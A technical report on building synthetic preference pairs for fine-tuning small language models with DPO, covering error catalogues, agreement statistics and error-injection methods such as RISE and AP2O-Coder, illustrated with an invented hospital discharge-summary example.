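# Synthetic preference data for small-dataset fine-tuning: covering real errors and avoiding artefacts in generated pairs

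## Preference pairs and why small projects generate them

Synthetic preference data are training examples, written wholly or partly by machine, that show a language model which of two answers to a prompt is better. Each example, called a preference pair, contains the prompt, the better answer (marked "chosen") and the worse answer (marked "rejected"). In a hospital, the prompt might be a patient's notes and the answers two summaries of the stay, one with the right dose of a drug and one with the wrong dose. Developers use these pairs to fine-tune, or further train, a model that already writes fluently when they want it to do one job well and have few examples from experts.

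Preference data can take other forms, such as rankings of several answers, numerical ratings or written critiques, but pairs remain common because they are simple, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Pairs are also easier to judge. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), points out that someone who cannot tell whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still be sure which of two answers is more accurate. These choices are still judgments, made by raters who work under time pressure, disagree with one another, and sometimes prefer an answer because it is longer or sounds more confident.

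### Training on good answers alone

Each example in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) consists of a prompt x and one good answer y, which the model learns to reproduce. Training raises π(y | x), the probability the model assigns to y given x, by lowering the loss −log π(y | x). The example contains no bad answer, so it doesn't directly show which mistakes to avoid.

SFT can make medical summaries less faithful to their source. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, turn accounts of hospital stays into discharge instructions. Clinicians who did not know which system wrote each text counted the hallucinations, meaning statements that the source contradicted or did not support. They found 29 before fine-tuning, 57 after SFT on clinician-written instructions, and 15 after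 training on machine-generated preference pairs.

A likely reason for the rise is that clinicians have information that the model was not given. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 encounters in which an AI product had drafted part of the clinical note. They estimate that over 45% of clinician-edited notes contain at least one addition or change with no basis in the model's input, such as a remark from an unrecorded conversation. Training a model to reproduce such notes teaches it to invent plausible facts. When Jeong and colleagues trained three small models on simulated edits of this kind, all three became less faithful to the patient's records. One of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point accuracy scale. Removing the unsupported edits before training prevented most of the damage.

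The two runs used different texts, so the difference between the 57 and the 15 can't be attributed solely to the choice between SFT and preference training. A preference pair whose chosen answer contains unsupported facts would also teach the model to produce them.

### Turning comparisons into scores

To train on pairs, developers need a rule that connects a comparison to something a model can compute. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons long before language models existed. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the better-scoring answer wins more often the further it is ahead:

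P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(s(x, y₁)) / [exp(s(x, y₁)) + exp(s(x, y₂))] = σ(s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, s(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, and exp is the exponential function. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and comparisons alone cannot establish whether either answer is good.

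Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) stress in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that real preferences need not follow this rule. If half the doctors in a department want short summaries and half want long ones, no single score describes both groups.

Developers can apply the rule directly by training a reward model, which gives each answer a score. They train it on preference pairs by minimising −log σ(s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. This procedure requires holding four models in memory at once, according to Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*.

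### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, measured against a frozen copy of the model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the reinforcement-learning problem just described and showed that its ideal solution ties each answer's score to the model's own probabilities. The score equals β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term is hopelessly expensive to compute, but it is the same for both answers in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between scores, so the term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss for one pair:

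L = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

In this formula, π is the model in training and π₀ is the frozen copy, normally the model after SFT. The prompt is x, the chosen answer is y⁺ and the rejected answer is y⁻; log is the natural logarithm and σ is the logistic function. The positive number β sets how strongly the penalty ties the model to the frozen copy. Each of the two inner logarithms is a log-probability ratio, which measures how far training has moved the probability of one answer. Training lowers the average of L over all pairs.

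Suppose that at some point the ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The model now gives the chosen answer about 7.4 times the probability that the frozen copy gives it, and the rejected answer about a twentieth. Let β be 0.1, which Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, call the default. The step then runs as follows:

- The margin, the quantity inside σ, is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5.
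- The modelled preference for the chosen answer is σ(0.5) = 0.6225, or 62%.
- The loss is −log 0.6225 = 0.47.

Before the first step, the model and its copy are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, the modelled preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Compared with that starting point, the model has made some progress on this pair. The pair's weight in the next update is σ(−0.5), or 0.38, down from 0.50, because DPO gives most weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

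Ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same margin of 0.5 and the same loss, although the chosen answer would have become less probable than at the start. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that DPO controls the gap between the two answers, but not whether both become more probable, both become less probable, or one rises while the other falls.

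Xiao and colleagues report that DPO handles noisy preference labels and prompts unlike those in training less well than a separate reward model does. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* that DPO is still widely used because it costs less than training on newly generated answers and works where no program can check whether an answer is right, and both reasons matter to a hospital.

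How much DPO adds to SFT depends on the task. In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran SFT and then DPO on two small models. With 300 training examples, SFT alone taught Llama 3 8B to recognise descriptions of urinary tract infections almost perfectly, and DPO did not improve it further. On open-ended questions from medical board exams, with about 4,100 training examples, SFT raised the same model's accuracy from 7% to 28%, and DPO then raised it to 36%.

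### The reason for a preference is missing from the loss

The DPO loss depends on the probabilities of two texts and on which one is marked as chosen, but not on why it was chosen. If the chosen summary has the right dose but is also shorter and uses bullet points, the model can lower its loss by favouring right doses, short texts, bullet points, or a mixture of all three. A reward model's loss also leaves out the reason for the choice.

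Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, make this point precise for a simplified model whose scores are weighted sums of features. In that model, every feature that differs between the two answers enters the margin in the same way, whether or not anyone intended it to matter, and adding more pairs from the same source does not fix the problem. Medical text is especially vulnerable to this problem. In radiology reports, critical findings are tightly interwoven with wording differences that have no clinical meaning, according to *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026).

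Machine-made preference pairs are prone to artefacts, which are features that predict which answer is chosen but have nothing to do with the intended quality. For example, in the summarisation task in the study by Savage and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote every chosen summary and Llama 2 every rejected one, so quality and authorship always changed together. GPT-4 also graded the results. Llama 3's average grade on a five-point scale rose from 4.21 after SFT to 4.34 after DPO, which could reflect better summaries, summaries more like GPT-4's own, or both.

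### Who wrote the two answers

An answer is on-policy if the model being trained wrote it and off-policy if it came from anywhere else, such as another model, a person or a program that alters text. In the on-policy setup that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe, the model answers each prompt twice, and a language model acting as a judge picks the better answer. In the off-policy version, other models write both answers.

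The difference matters because a rejected answer is most useful when it contains a mistake the model would really make, and an on-policy answer does so because the model wrote it. Off-policy chosen answers can also make the model worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues imagine training a model whose answers usually deserve 9 out of 10 on pairs where the chosen answer deserves 8 and the rejected one 6. Even if every score is correct, the model may get worse by moving towards the 8. They had in mind UltraFeedback, a popular dataset that developers were using in 2024 to train models of Llama 3 8B's class. Models weaker than Llama 3 8B had written about 80% of its winning answers.

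Corrected drafts fall between the two types. The model writes a draft and an expert edits it. The edited text becomes the chosen answer and the draft becomes the rejected one, so only the rejected answer is on-policy. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) note in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that one such record can be used for both methods, since the edited text alone is an SFT example and the two texts together are a preference pair.

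### Why expert pairs are scarce

"Small" here means from tens to a few thousand expert pairs. Savage and colleagues deliberately kept each of their training sets below 5,000 examples because a single hospital or clinic can't collect the 30,000 or more used in many published studies. By contrast, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) used a general-purpose dialogue dataset of 170,000 conversations.

Expert time is the most obvious limit. Jeong and colleagues asked nurse practitioners to compare pairs of hospital summaries for faithfulness to the patient's records, and 90 judgments took 30 hours, or 20 minutes each. At that pace, 400 comparisons would take one expert about 133 hours. Having three experts judge each pair, enough for a majority vote, would take 400 hours in total. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* that a machine-made pair can cost about a cent.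 Edits that clinicians make in their ordinary work cost nothing extra, but they mix real corrections with personal style and with facts the model was never given.

Privacy concerns keep hospitals from pooling their data. Jeong and colleagues found no public collection of real clinician edits, so they had to simulate edits from an older public dataset. Savage and colleagues used artificial discharge notes partly so that they could share their data and models, but they kept the models trained on real patients' messages private.

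A small dataset can also miss rare errors. If a model makes a certain mistake in one summary out of 100, a sample of 300 will contain about three cases on average, with a 5% chance of containing none. For a mistake that occurs once in 500 summaries, the chance of finding none is 55%. Some of the most dangerous errors may be this rare, and a few hundred more corrections would barely help.

### A hospital with 400 corrected summaries

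From here on, this report uses an invented example with invented figures. A hospital team uses a language model to draft discharge summaries, which describe a patient's stay for their next doctor. Clinicians have corrected 400 drafts. For each one, the team has the patient's notes (the prompt), the model's draft (the rejected answer) and the corrected version (the chosen answer). The team uses 300 of these records to build pairs and keeps the other 100 for testing. No patient appears in both groups, and nobody looks at the test records while designing the training data.

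The team could train on the 300 real pairs alone, but it would rather have several thousand, so it plans to use a generator (a model or program that writes one or both answers of a synthetic pair). Whether this helps depends on whether the generated errors resemble the real ones, and on whether the model learns the intended difference between the two answers or some other difference that accompanies it.

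The results of Seethakantha and colleagues show why the resemblance matters. They built their pairs with a program that matches medical terms in a summary against terms in the source, had the model revise whatever the program flagged, and marked the revision as chosen. Training on these pairs cut the number of unsupported diagnoses and other conditions from 8 to 3. The number of statements that contradicted the source stayed at 8, perhaps because a statement can contradict the source while using only terms that appear in it.

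Closely matching the real errors would not be enough for the hospital, though. Suppose its generator inserts exactly the wrong doses that the model tends to write, but also makes each altered sentence a few words longer. The model could then lower its loss by learning to write shorter sentences, without its doses becoming more accurate.

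## Finding out which errors the model really makes

Before generating any pairs, the hospital team needs an error catalogue, which lists the types of error in its model's real drafts and how often each occurs. The team will use the catalogue to decide which errors its generator should produce and in what proportions, so a mistake in it carries over into thousands of pairs.

### Reading and sorting

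Most of the work is reading. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, describe a procedure adapted from qualitative research. With a second reader added, it runs as follows:

1. Collect a sample of the model's own outputs on real prompts.
2. Have someone who knows the field read them and write free notes on whatever is wrong.
3. Group the notes into types and write a definition for each.
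4. Have a second person label part of the sample independently, and report how well the two agree.
5. Count the errors of each type, and keep reading until new outputs stop revealing new types or changing the old ones.

*How many examples do I need for an eval?* (2026), a later guide by the same two authors, recommends reviewing at least 100 outputs. An expert should read the first 30 without help from a language model, because the model's guesses can bias the expert. A model can then search the rest for similar errors, and the expert accepts or rejects each suggestion.

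They also advise choosing a diverse sample, which helps to find types of error but distorts their frequencies. If the hospital takes ten drafts from every ward, errors typical of a small ward will look more common than they are. Frequencies should come from a random sample of the drafts the model writes in ordinary use.

The team can start with the hospital's 300 corrected drafts, since each correction may mark an error by the model. But some edits change the style or add facts that the model was never given, so the team has to check each one against the patient's notes. A missing fact counts as an omission only if the notes contained it.

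Omissions are hard to collect because a reader has to know the whole record to notice a gap. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians gave feedback on 147 AI-written chart summaries and reported missing information more often than hallucinations. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) gives the totals as 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. It also presents a program that learns from old clinician-written summaries which parts of a record doctors usually include, then lists important sentences that an AI-written summary leaves out. In 24 of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the program found at least one omission that two clinicians both considered clinically meaningful. Clinicians correcting drafts between other tasks probably miss some omissions, so a catalogue based on their edits is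 likely to undercount them.

A catalogue also depends on its categories. The guidelines that Seethakantha and colleagues followed list eleven types of hallucination and no omissions. Some of their labelling rules are worth copying: annotators mark the shortest stretch of text that would have to change, mark one error at a time, and use the most specific type that fits. Their types are less suitable for generating pairs. "Contradicted fact" covers both a pacemaker rate of 50 in the summary when the source has 40, and a denied allergy that the source records. A generator would need different instructions for these two errors, so the hospital counts wrong numbers and wrong negations separately.

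### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two people choose the same label. It can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the observed agreement, and c is the agreement two people would reach by chance if they assigned labels at random but each used every label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

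In one comparison, Lin and colleagues had two clinicians judge 250 candidate omissions proposed by a language model. The clinicians gave the same verdict on 73.6% of them, but accepted only 20% on average. Two people accepting 20% at random would agree 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of the time, so kappa is about (0.736 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.18. The clinicians therefore agreed on which omissions mattered only slightly more often than they would by chance. On the more factual question of whether a summary reflected a given sentence from the notes, two clinicians agreed on 81% of 300 sentences, and kappa, in a version that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.65.

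People also differ over where the errors are. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports that two groups of annotators marked 176 and 154 errors in the same summaries. Their agreement (F1, on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.34 when the marks only had to overlap and 0.20 when the error type also had to match. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found F1 scores between 0.44 and 0.80 for pairs of clinicians marking hallucinated sentences in medical summaries. These scores are rough because each clinician marked only 2 to 32 such sentences per dataset.

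The hospital should therefore report two figures, one for whether its two clinicians mark the same places and one for whether they then choose the same error type. If the clinicians keep confusing two types, the team can merge those types or rewrite their definitions and label again.

### How many faulty outputs are enough

Suppose an error type occurs in a share p of faulty outputs. The chance that one randomly chosen faulty output lacks it is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. This gives

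P(the type appears at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an error type makes up 3% of faulty outputs, a sample of 100 faulty outputs has a 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95% chance of including it. For a type with frequency p, a 95% chance requires roughly 3/p faulty outputs, which is about 30 for a 10% type and 1,500 for a 0.2% type. If half of the drafts contain an error, the team has to read twice as many drafts.

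These figures are for one error type at a time. If ten types each make up 3% of faulty outputs, a sample of 100 faulty outputs has only about a 61% chance of including all ten. A single example may also be too little to define a type well, and it takes about 210 faulty outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing a 3% type at least three times.

The formula assumes that the sample comes from the same kind of prompts as the model's future work, and a sample from other prompts can miss common errors. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes*, sorted the mistakes that GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder made on more than 2,000 programming problems into 17 types. Earlier studies, most of which used far fewer problems, had missed ten of these types. Most of the ten were rare, but one, wrong mathematics, made up 14% of the mistakes. The chance that a random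 sample of 100 mistakes would miss a type that common is less than one in a million, so it is more likely that the earlier studies used problems that needed less mathematics, looked at different models, or filed the same mistakes under other headings.

### The hospital's catalogue

In the invented example, the team finds 200 errors in its 300 drafts:

| Error type | Invented example | Errors | Share |
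|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The draft leaves out that the patient stopped taking a blood thinner | 80 | 40% |
| Wrong number | 50 mg instead of 5 mg | 40 | 20% |
| Wrong timing | A follow-up scan in six months instead of six weeks | 30 | 15% |
| Unsupported addition | A physiotherapy referral that is not in the notes | 30 | 15% |
| Wrong negation | "No known allergies" for a patient allergic to penicillin | 14 | 7% |
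| Other | Left instead of right (twice), and four types that occur once each | 6 | 3% |

Even with 200 errors, the shares are approximate. The 95% confidence interval for omissions runs from about 33% to 47%, and the one for wrong negations from about 4% to 11%. Both intervals are too narrow if errors cluster, as when one confusing set of notes leads to five wrong numbers in the same draft.

The team would also like to know how many errors belong to types it hasn't seen. The formula above can't answer this, because it needs a frequency for each type. The Good–Turing estimate needs only the sample:

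share of errors that belong to unseen types ≈ N₁ / n

N₁ is the number of error types seen exactly once, and n is the total number of errors. Alan Turing developed the estimate and I. J. Good published it in 1953, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025).

The estimate works because each of the 200 errors can be treated as if it came after the other 199. Its type would then be new only if it occurs once in the sample. N₁/n is the share of such errors, so it is a good estimate of the chance that the next error will be of a new type. The expected value of N₁/n is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ over all types, while the expected share of unseen types is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ. For rare types the two are almost equal.

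The hospital has four types seen once, so the estimate is 4/200, or 2%. One of the intervals that Chang and colleagues tested also uses N₂, the number of types seen exactly twice:

N₁/n ± 1.96 × √(N₁ + 2N₂) / n = 0.02 ± 1.96 × √6 / 200 = 0.02 ± 0.024

Since a share can't be negative, the range is 0 to 4.4%. The team can be fairly confident that the catalogue covers at least 95% of the model's errors by type.

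The 2% estimate depends on how finely the team divides errors into types. If it split "wrong number" into types such as wrong dose, wrong laboratory value and wrong heart rate, more types would occur only once and the estimate would rise. If it counted exact errors, such as 50 mg of one drug instead of 5 mg, nearly every error would be unique and the estimate would be close to 100%. So the 2% doesn't mean the team has seen 98% of the exact errors its model can make.

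The invented catalogue is also tidier than some catalogues of real errors. *MiRL* (2026) describes a catalogue of errors made by AI agents that use the command line. A language model proposed the error types and labelled the errors. A few types covered about half of the faulty steps, and the rest fell into a long tail of rare types.

How often an error occurs is a poor guide to how much harm it does. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests coding agents on web applications that change over time, found almost no link between how often an agent's commands failed and the quality of the finished application, because agents noticed these failures and repaired them in the next step. Rare errors can also be serious. One of the few hallucinations reported to Kahl and colleagues changed a patient's "moderate" heart-valve narrowing to "severe", which could have led to the wrong treatment. The hospital should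 record both the type and the seriousness of each error.

Some errors can be fixed without training data. *Automated generation of discharge summaries* reports that a model got the patient's age wrong in about a third of 25 German summaries, and proposes calculating the age beforehand and including it in the input.

### AP2O-Coder: training from an error catalogue

In programming, software can do much of the labelling. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *AP2O-Coder*, built a training method around a catalogue that they call an error notebook. It has four steps:

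1. The model writes many answers to each programming problem, and unit tests, which check a program's results on known inputs, separate the passing answers from the failing ones.
2. A Python interpreter runs each failing answer and labels it with the resulting error, such as SyntaxError or IndexError. The labels give the frequency of each type.
3. Training works through the types in order of frequency, either from common to rare or from rare to common. For each problem, it pairs a failing answer of the current type (rejected) with a randomly drawn passing answer (chosen) and applies the DPO loss.
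4. At intervals, the partly trained model answers a small set of validation problems, and the interpreter labels its new failures. Training then adds stored failures from step 1 in the proportions of these new errors.

The fourth step keeps the catalogue's frequencies up to date as the model improves. The stored failures stay the same, so if a type of error first appears during training, there are no examples of it to add.

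By default, Zhang and colleagues trained on 384 Python problems. The table gives the percentage of problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, that four of their twelve code models solved at the first attempt:

| Model | Before training | Plain DPO | Rare errors first | Common errors first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 53.0 | 56.8 | 61.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 87.1 | 87.9 | 88.1 | 88.9 |
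| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 91.5 | 91.0 | 91.8 | 92.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 46.2 | 45.2 | 47.9 | 49.6 |

The largest gain over the best competing method was 3.1 percentage points. On LiveCodeBench, a harder test, the 7B model went from 18.3% to 19.0%. The method needed between 4% and 60% as many pairs as plain DPO to reach its best result, and that saving may matter more to a small project than the gains in score.

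Small models did better when training began with rare errors, and large ones when it began with common errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak models need to see a variety of errors early, while larger models benefit from seeing it near the end. But when the team trained on a different set of problems, starting with rare errors was slightly better even for models with 3 billion parameters or more, and it was also better for general-purpose models with 7 billion or more, so a developer would have to test both orders.

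Updating the frequencies seems to matter more than the order. Without the fourth step, the 7B model's score on another test, MBPP, fell from 85.4% to 82.1% with common errors first, and from 84.9% to 82.7% with rare errors first. Plain DPO, which uses neither ordering nor updating, scored 83.5%.

The interpreter's labels also give fairly little detail about the errors. In the validation run that Zhang and colleagues describe, the most common label was "WrongResult", which means only that the program ran and gave a wrong answer. The run began with just 19 failures, so the updated frequencies were rough.

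No interpreter can check discharge summaries, so the hospital would need clinicians or a judge to label each new batch of errors, which would bring the disagreements described above.

### How the catalogue changes with the model and the task

An error catalogue made for one model may be of little use for another. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) examined 86,726 programs written by seven language models in C, C++, Java and Rust. Each program had either failed to compile (the step that turns code into a runnable program) or crashed when run. Two experts labelled 600 of them by hand, and their agreement on the crashes, measured by kappa, was about 0.62. GPT-4.1-mini then labelled the full set. It matched the experts' agreed labels exactly in 81% to 91% of cases, depending on the language and on whether the program had crashed or failed to compile.

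Some errors were much more common in one model than in another. Forgetting to import a needed library caused 93.2% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's compilation errors in C++, but only 1 of the 102 made by GPT-oss 120B. Preference pairs built around missing imports would have addressed nearly all of Gemini's compilation errors but almost none of GPT-oss's.

The mix of errors also varied with the task and the prompt. Across all seven models, missing imports made up 56.6% of compilation errors in C++ and 8.1% in Java, where programs need fewer imports. They made up 38.9% of compilation errors on the easiest problems and 25.7% on the hardest. When Nogueira and colleagues had the models reason step by step before writing C++, the share fell from 56.6% to 40.7%.

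Some differences came from how errors are detected. Numbers too large for their data type caused 44% of the crashes in Rust, but at most about 5% in any of the other languages. Rust checks for this error when run in debug mode, while the other three usually continue with a wrong value. A similar bias could affect the hospital if its clinicians notice wrong doses more easily than missing ones.

These programs came mostly from older models writing short solutions to contest problems. With newer models and larger tasks, compilation is less of an obstacle. In *EvoWeb*, the application failed to build after 2.5% of the requests given to Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, but had runtime errors after 36.6%. *Pairing Matters* (2026) sorted 1,100 failed coding-agent runs into five types and found that the mix differed between models.

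Fine-tuning can also change the mix of errors a model makes, though it doesn't always. Nogueira and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 14B with the version specialised for code. The specialised version made 970 compilation errors in C++ instead of 2,486, but the mix was nearly the same, with missing imports at 55.9% and 53.5%. By contrast, *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) found a change in the mix when it compared 300 wrong answers from a 7B model before training with 300 afterwards, on the task of turning written problems into mathematical ones. Simple errors, such as the wrong variable type, had become less common, and harder ones, such as leaving out constraints in complex problems, had become dominant.

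In the medical results of Seethakantha and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B's unsupported procedures rose from 2 to 11 and its unsupported medications from 1 to 8 after SFT on clinician-written instructions, while contradicted facts fell from 8 to 7. If the hospital catalogues errors in the original model's drafts and then runs SFT, the catalogue could be out of date by the time DPO starts. The team should at least read a fresh sample of drafts after SFT, for patients outside both the 300 training records and the 100 test records.

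## Making rejected answers by adding errors to good ones

Error injection adds a selected type of error to a copy of a good answer. The original becomes the chosen answer and the copy the rejected one, so the developer knows which is better without asking an expert, and also knows what the error is and where to find it. This is the most direct way for the hospital team to turn its catalogue into training data. Omissions make up 40% of its model's errors, so the team can ask the generator for omissions in 40% of the pairs.

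### The procedure

A full pipeline has five steps:

1. Pick a good answer.
2. Pick an error type, either at random or in the proportions of a catalogue.
3. Have a program or a language model make the edit, changing as little text as possible.
4. Check that the edited answer is really wrong, and that the error is of the type requested.
5. Discard pairs in which too much text has changed. The usual measure is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.

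The projects described below each leave out at least one of these steps.

The good answer must be selected carefully because any error already in it ends up in the chosen text. *ZINA* (2025), which trains a model to find and correct false statements in image descriptions, starts only from descriptions that annotators had judged free of hallucinations. It also records which inserted errors depend on one another. In a discharge summary, for example, a changed diagnosis could make the treatment look wrong too. The hospital can start from its corrected summaries once it has removed any facts that clinicians added from outside the notes.

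A program can make the edits predictably and with little compute. It can multiply a dose by ten or delete a sentence, but it can't tell whether the result makes sense. *Enhancing Vision-Language Compositional Understanding with Multimodal Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that hand-written rules often produce nonsensical or ungrammatical captions. It uses a language model to write both the right and wrong captions, so that they carry the same traces of the model.

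Researchers were already using language models to add errors to good answers in 2024. *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization* (2024) describes this for LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. LLaVA's own language component was instructed to change details in correct answers, such as whether an object was present or how many there were, while keeping the answers plausible. Meta used a similar method for the image-reading version of Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a language model put subtle errors into conversations from the fine-tuning data, and the altered versions served as rejected answers.

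### RISE: a model that damages its own solutions

Xu, Yu and colleagues tested error injection on mathematics in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (2024), using a method called RISE. They had found that about 75% of the errors made by Qwen2-7B, a small open model, were within a single solution step. In these cases, the model chose a sensible next step but then miscalculated, substituted a wrong value or dropped a term.

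RISE uses the model in training as its own editor:

1. The model solves each of about 9,000 problems five times. A solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the reference answer. One correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem form a full-solution pair.
2. The same model rewrites each step of the correct solution so that it contains an error of a randomly chosen type. There are five types: wrong calculations, wrong substitutions, omitted terms, terms in the wrong order and wrong symbols, such as a plus sign in place of a minus.
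3. A filter keeps an edited step only if its Levenshtein distance from the original is below a threshold. The main experiments used a threshold of 0.05, which presumably means 5% of the text's length.
4. From the edited steps that remain for each problem, RISE draws one at random for Qwen2 and three for Llama 3.1.

A typical editing prompt contains an instruction to change a number so that the calculation comes out wrong, plus the line "Do not state that errors have been made." Each edit changes only about ten tokens (words or pieces of words). The rejected steps count as on-policy because the trained model wrote them, but it wrote them on request, so they may contain mistakes it would never make unprompted.

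RISE does not check whether its edits actually introduce errors. Xu, Yu and colleagues argue that almost any change to a number or symbol breaks a mathematical solution. That is usually true, but swapping two terms in a sum leaves the total unchanged. A pair made that way would teach the model to prefer one correct step to another.

The training loss has three parts:

L = L(edited steps) + L(full solutions) + λ × 1[r(y⁺) < 0] × (−log π(y⁺ | x))

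The first part is the DPO loss for a single step, given the problem and the correct steps before it. The second is the ordinary DPO loss for a full-solution pair. The third is the SFT loss on the chosen text y⁺, weighted by λ = 0.05. The factor 1[r(y⁺) < 0] equals 1 when r(y⁺), the log-probability ratio of the chosen text, is negative and 0 otherwise, so the third part applies only when the chosen text has become less probable than it was before training.

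RISE raised Qwen2-7B's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 52.2% to 59.9% with about 4,500 training samples. (The paper reports a gain of 7.9 points, but the difference between these scores is 7.7.) The table shows the results when Xu, Yu and colleagues left out one part of RISE at a time. GSM8K is an easier set of school-level word problems, and all figures are percentages of problems solved.

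| Training | Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2-7B, MATH | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 52.2 | 84.0 | 48.3 |
| Full-solution pairs only (ordinary DPO) | 88.3 | 58.2 | 86.8 | 49.9 |
| Edited steps only | 88.0 | 58.1 | 86.6 | 50.3 |
| Both, without the SFT part | 88.2 | 59.4 | 87.4 | 50.7 |
| Complete RISE | 88.4 | 59.9 | 87.9 | 51.0 |

Most of the gain came without injected errors. Ordinary DPO on the model's own right and wrong solutions brought Qwen2-7B to 58.2% on MATH. The complete method added 1.7 points on MATH and 0.1 on GSM8K. The standard error of a score near 60% on the 5,000 MATH problems is about 0.7 points. In the table, edited steps alone did about as well as full-solution pairs, which shows that they can replace sampled mistakes. This is encouraging for a project that has good answers but few bad ones.

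RISE's advantage over ordinary DPO was even smaller for a stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 74.4% on MATH before training, 75.0% after DPO and 75.1% after RISE. Qwen2-72B rose by one point, from 68.8% to 69.8%. On AIME 2024, a much harder competition, the same model solved 4 of 30 problems both before and after training. Xu, Yu and colleagues suggest that its failures there did not come from subtle errors, so training it to avoid them could not help.

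### Did the choice of error types matter?

Xu, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o find the first error in each wrong solution and name its type. A manual check of 50 cases found it was right in 46. By GPT-4o's labels, RISE reduced wrong substitutions and omitted terms, while ordinary DPO did not. Errors outside the five types, mainly misunderstandings of the problem, became more common after either kind of training, though the increase was slightly smaller with RISE. Similarly, if the hospital trained only against wrong doses, omissions could become more common.

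The test scores are weaker evidence that exact types matter. When most of the injected errors were of a single type, Qwen2-7B scored between 58.6% and 59.0% on MATH, compared with 59.9% for a random mixture. A prompt that asked for any error, without naming a type, gave 59.7%. Variety may have helped a little, but naming the types made no visible difference, possibly because a model asked for any mistake in a calculation tends to produce the common kinds anyway. That is less likely in a discharge summary, where a generator could satisfy the same request with a spelling mistake.

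The best number of edited steps per problem differed between the two models Xu, Yu and colleagues tested. Qwen2-7B's accuracy fell with more than one, while Llama 3.1 8B did best with three, perhaps because its solutions have about three more steps. Loosening the filtering threshold from 0.05 to 0.2 also lowered Qwen2-7B's score slightly, from 59.9% to 59.3% on MATH and from 88.4% to 87.7% on GSM8K.

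The method also worked on programming, where Xu, Yu and colleagues used the prompt that names no error type. They obtained 873 full-solution pairs from about 2,000 programming tasks, and pairs made by editing brought the total to 1,473. Qwen2-7B scored 43.9% on the HumanEval test before training, 46.3% after DPO and 47.6% after RISE. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so RISE's lead over DPO is about two problems. The team did not test RISE on medicine, law or finance, where an answer depends on outside knowledge.

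### MediPhi: twelve error types drawn at random

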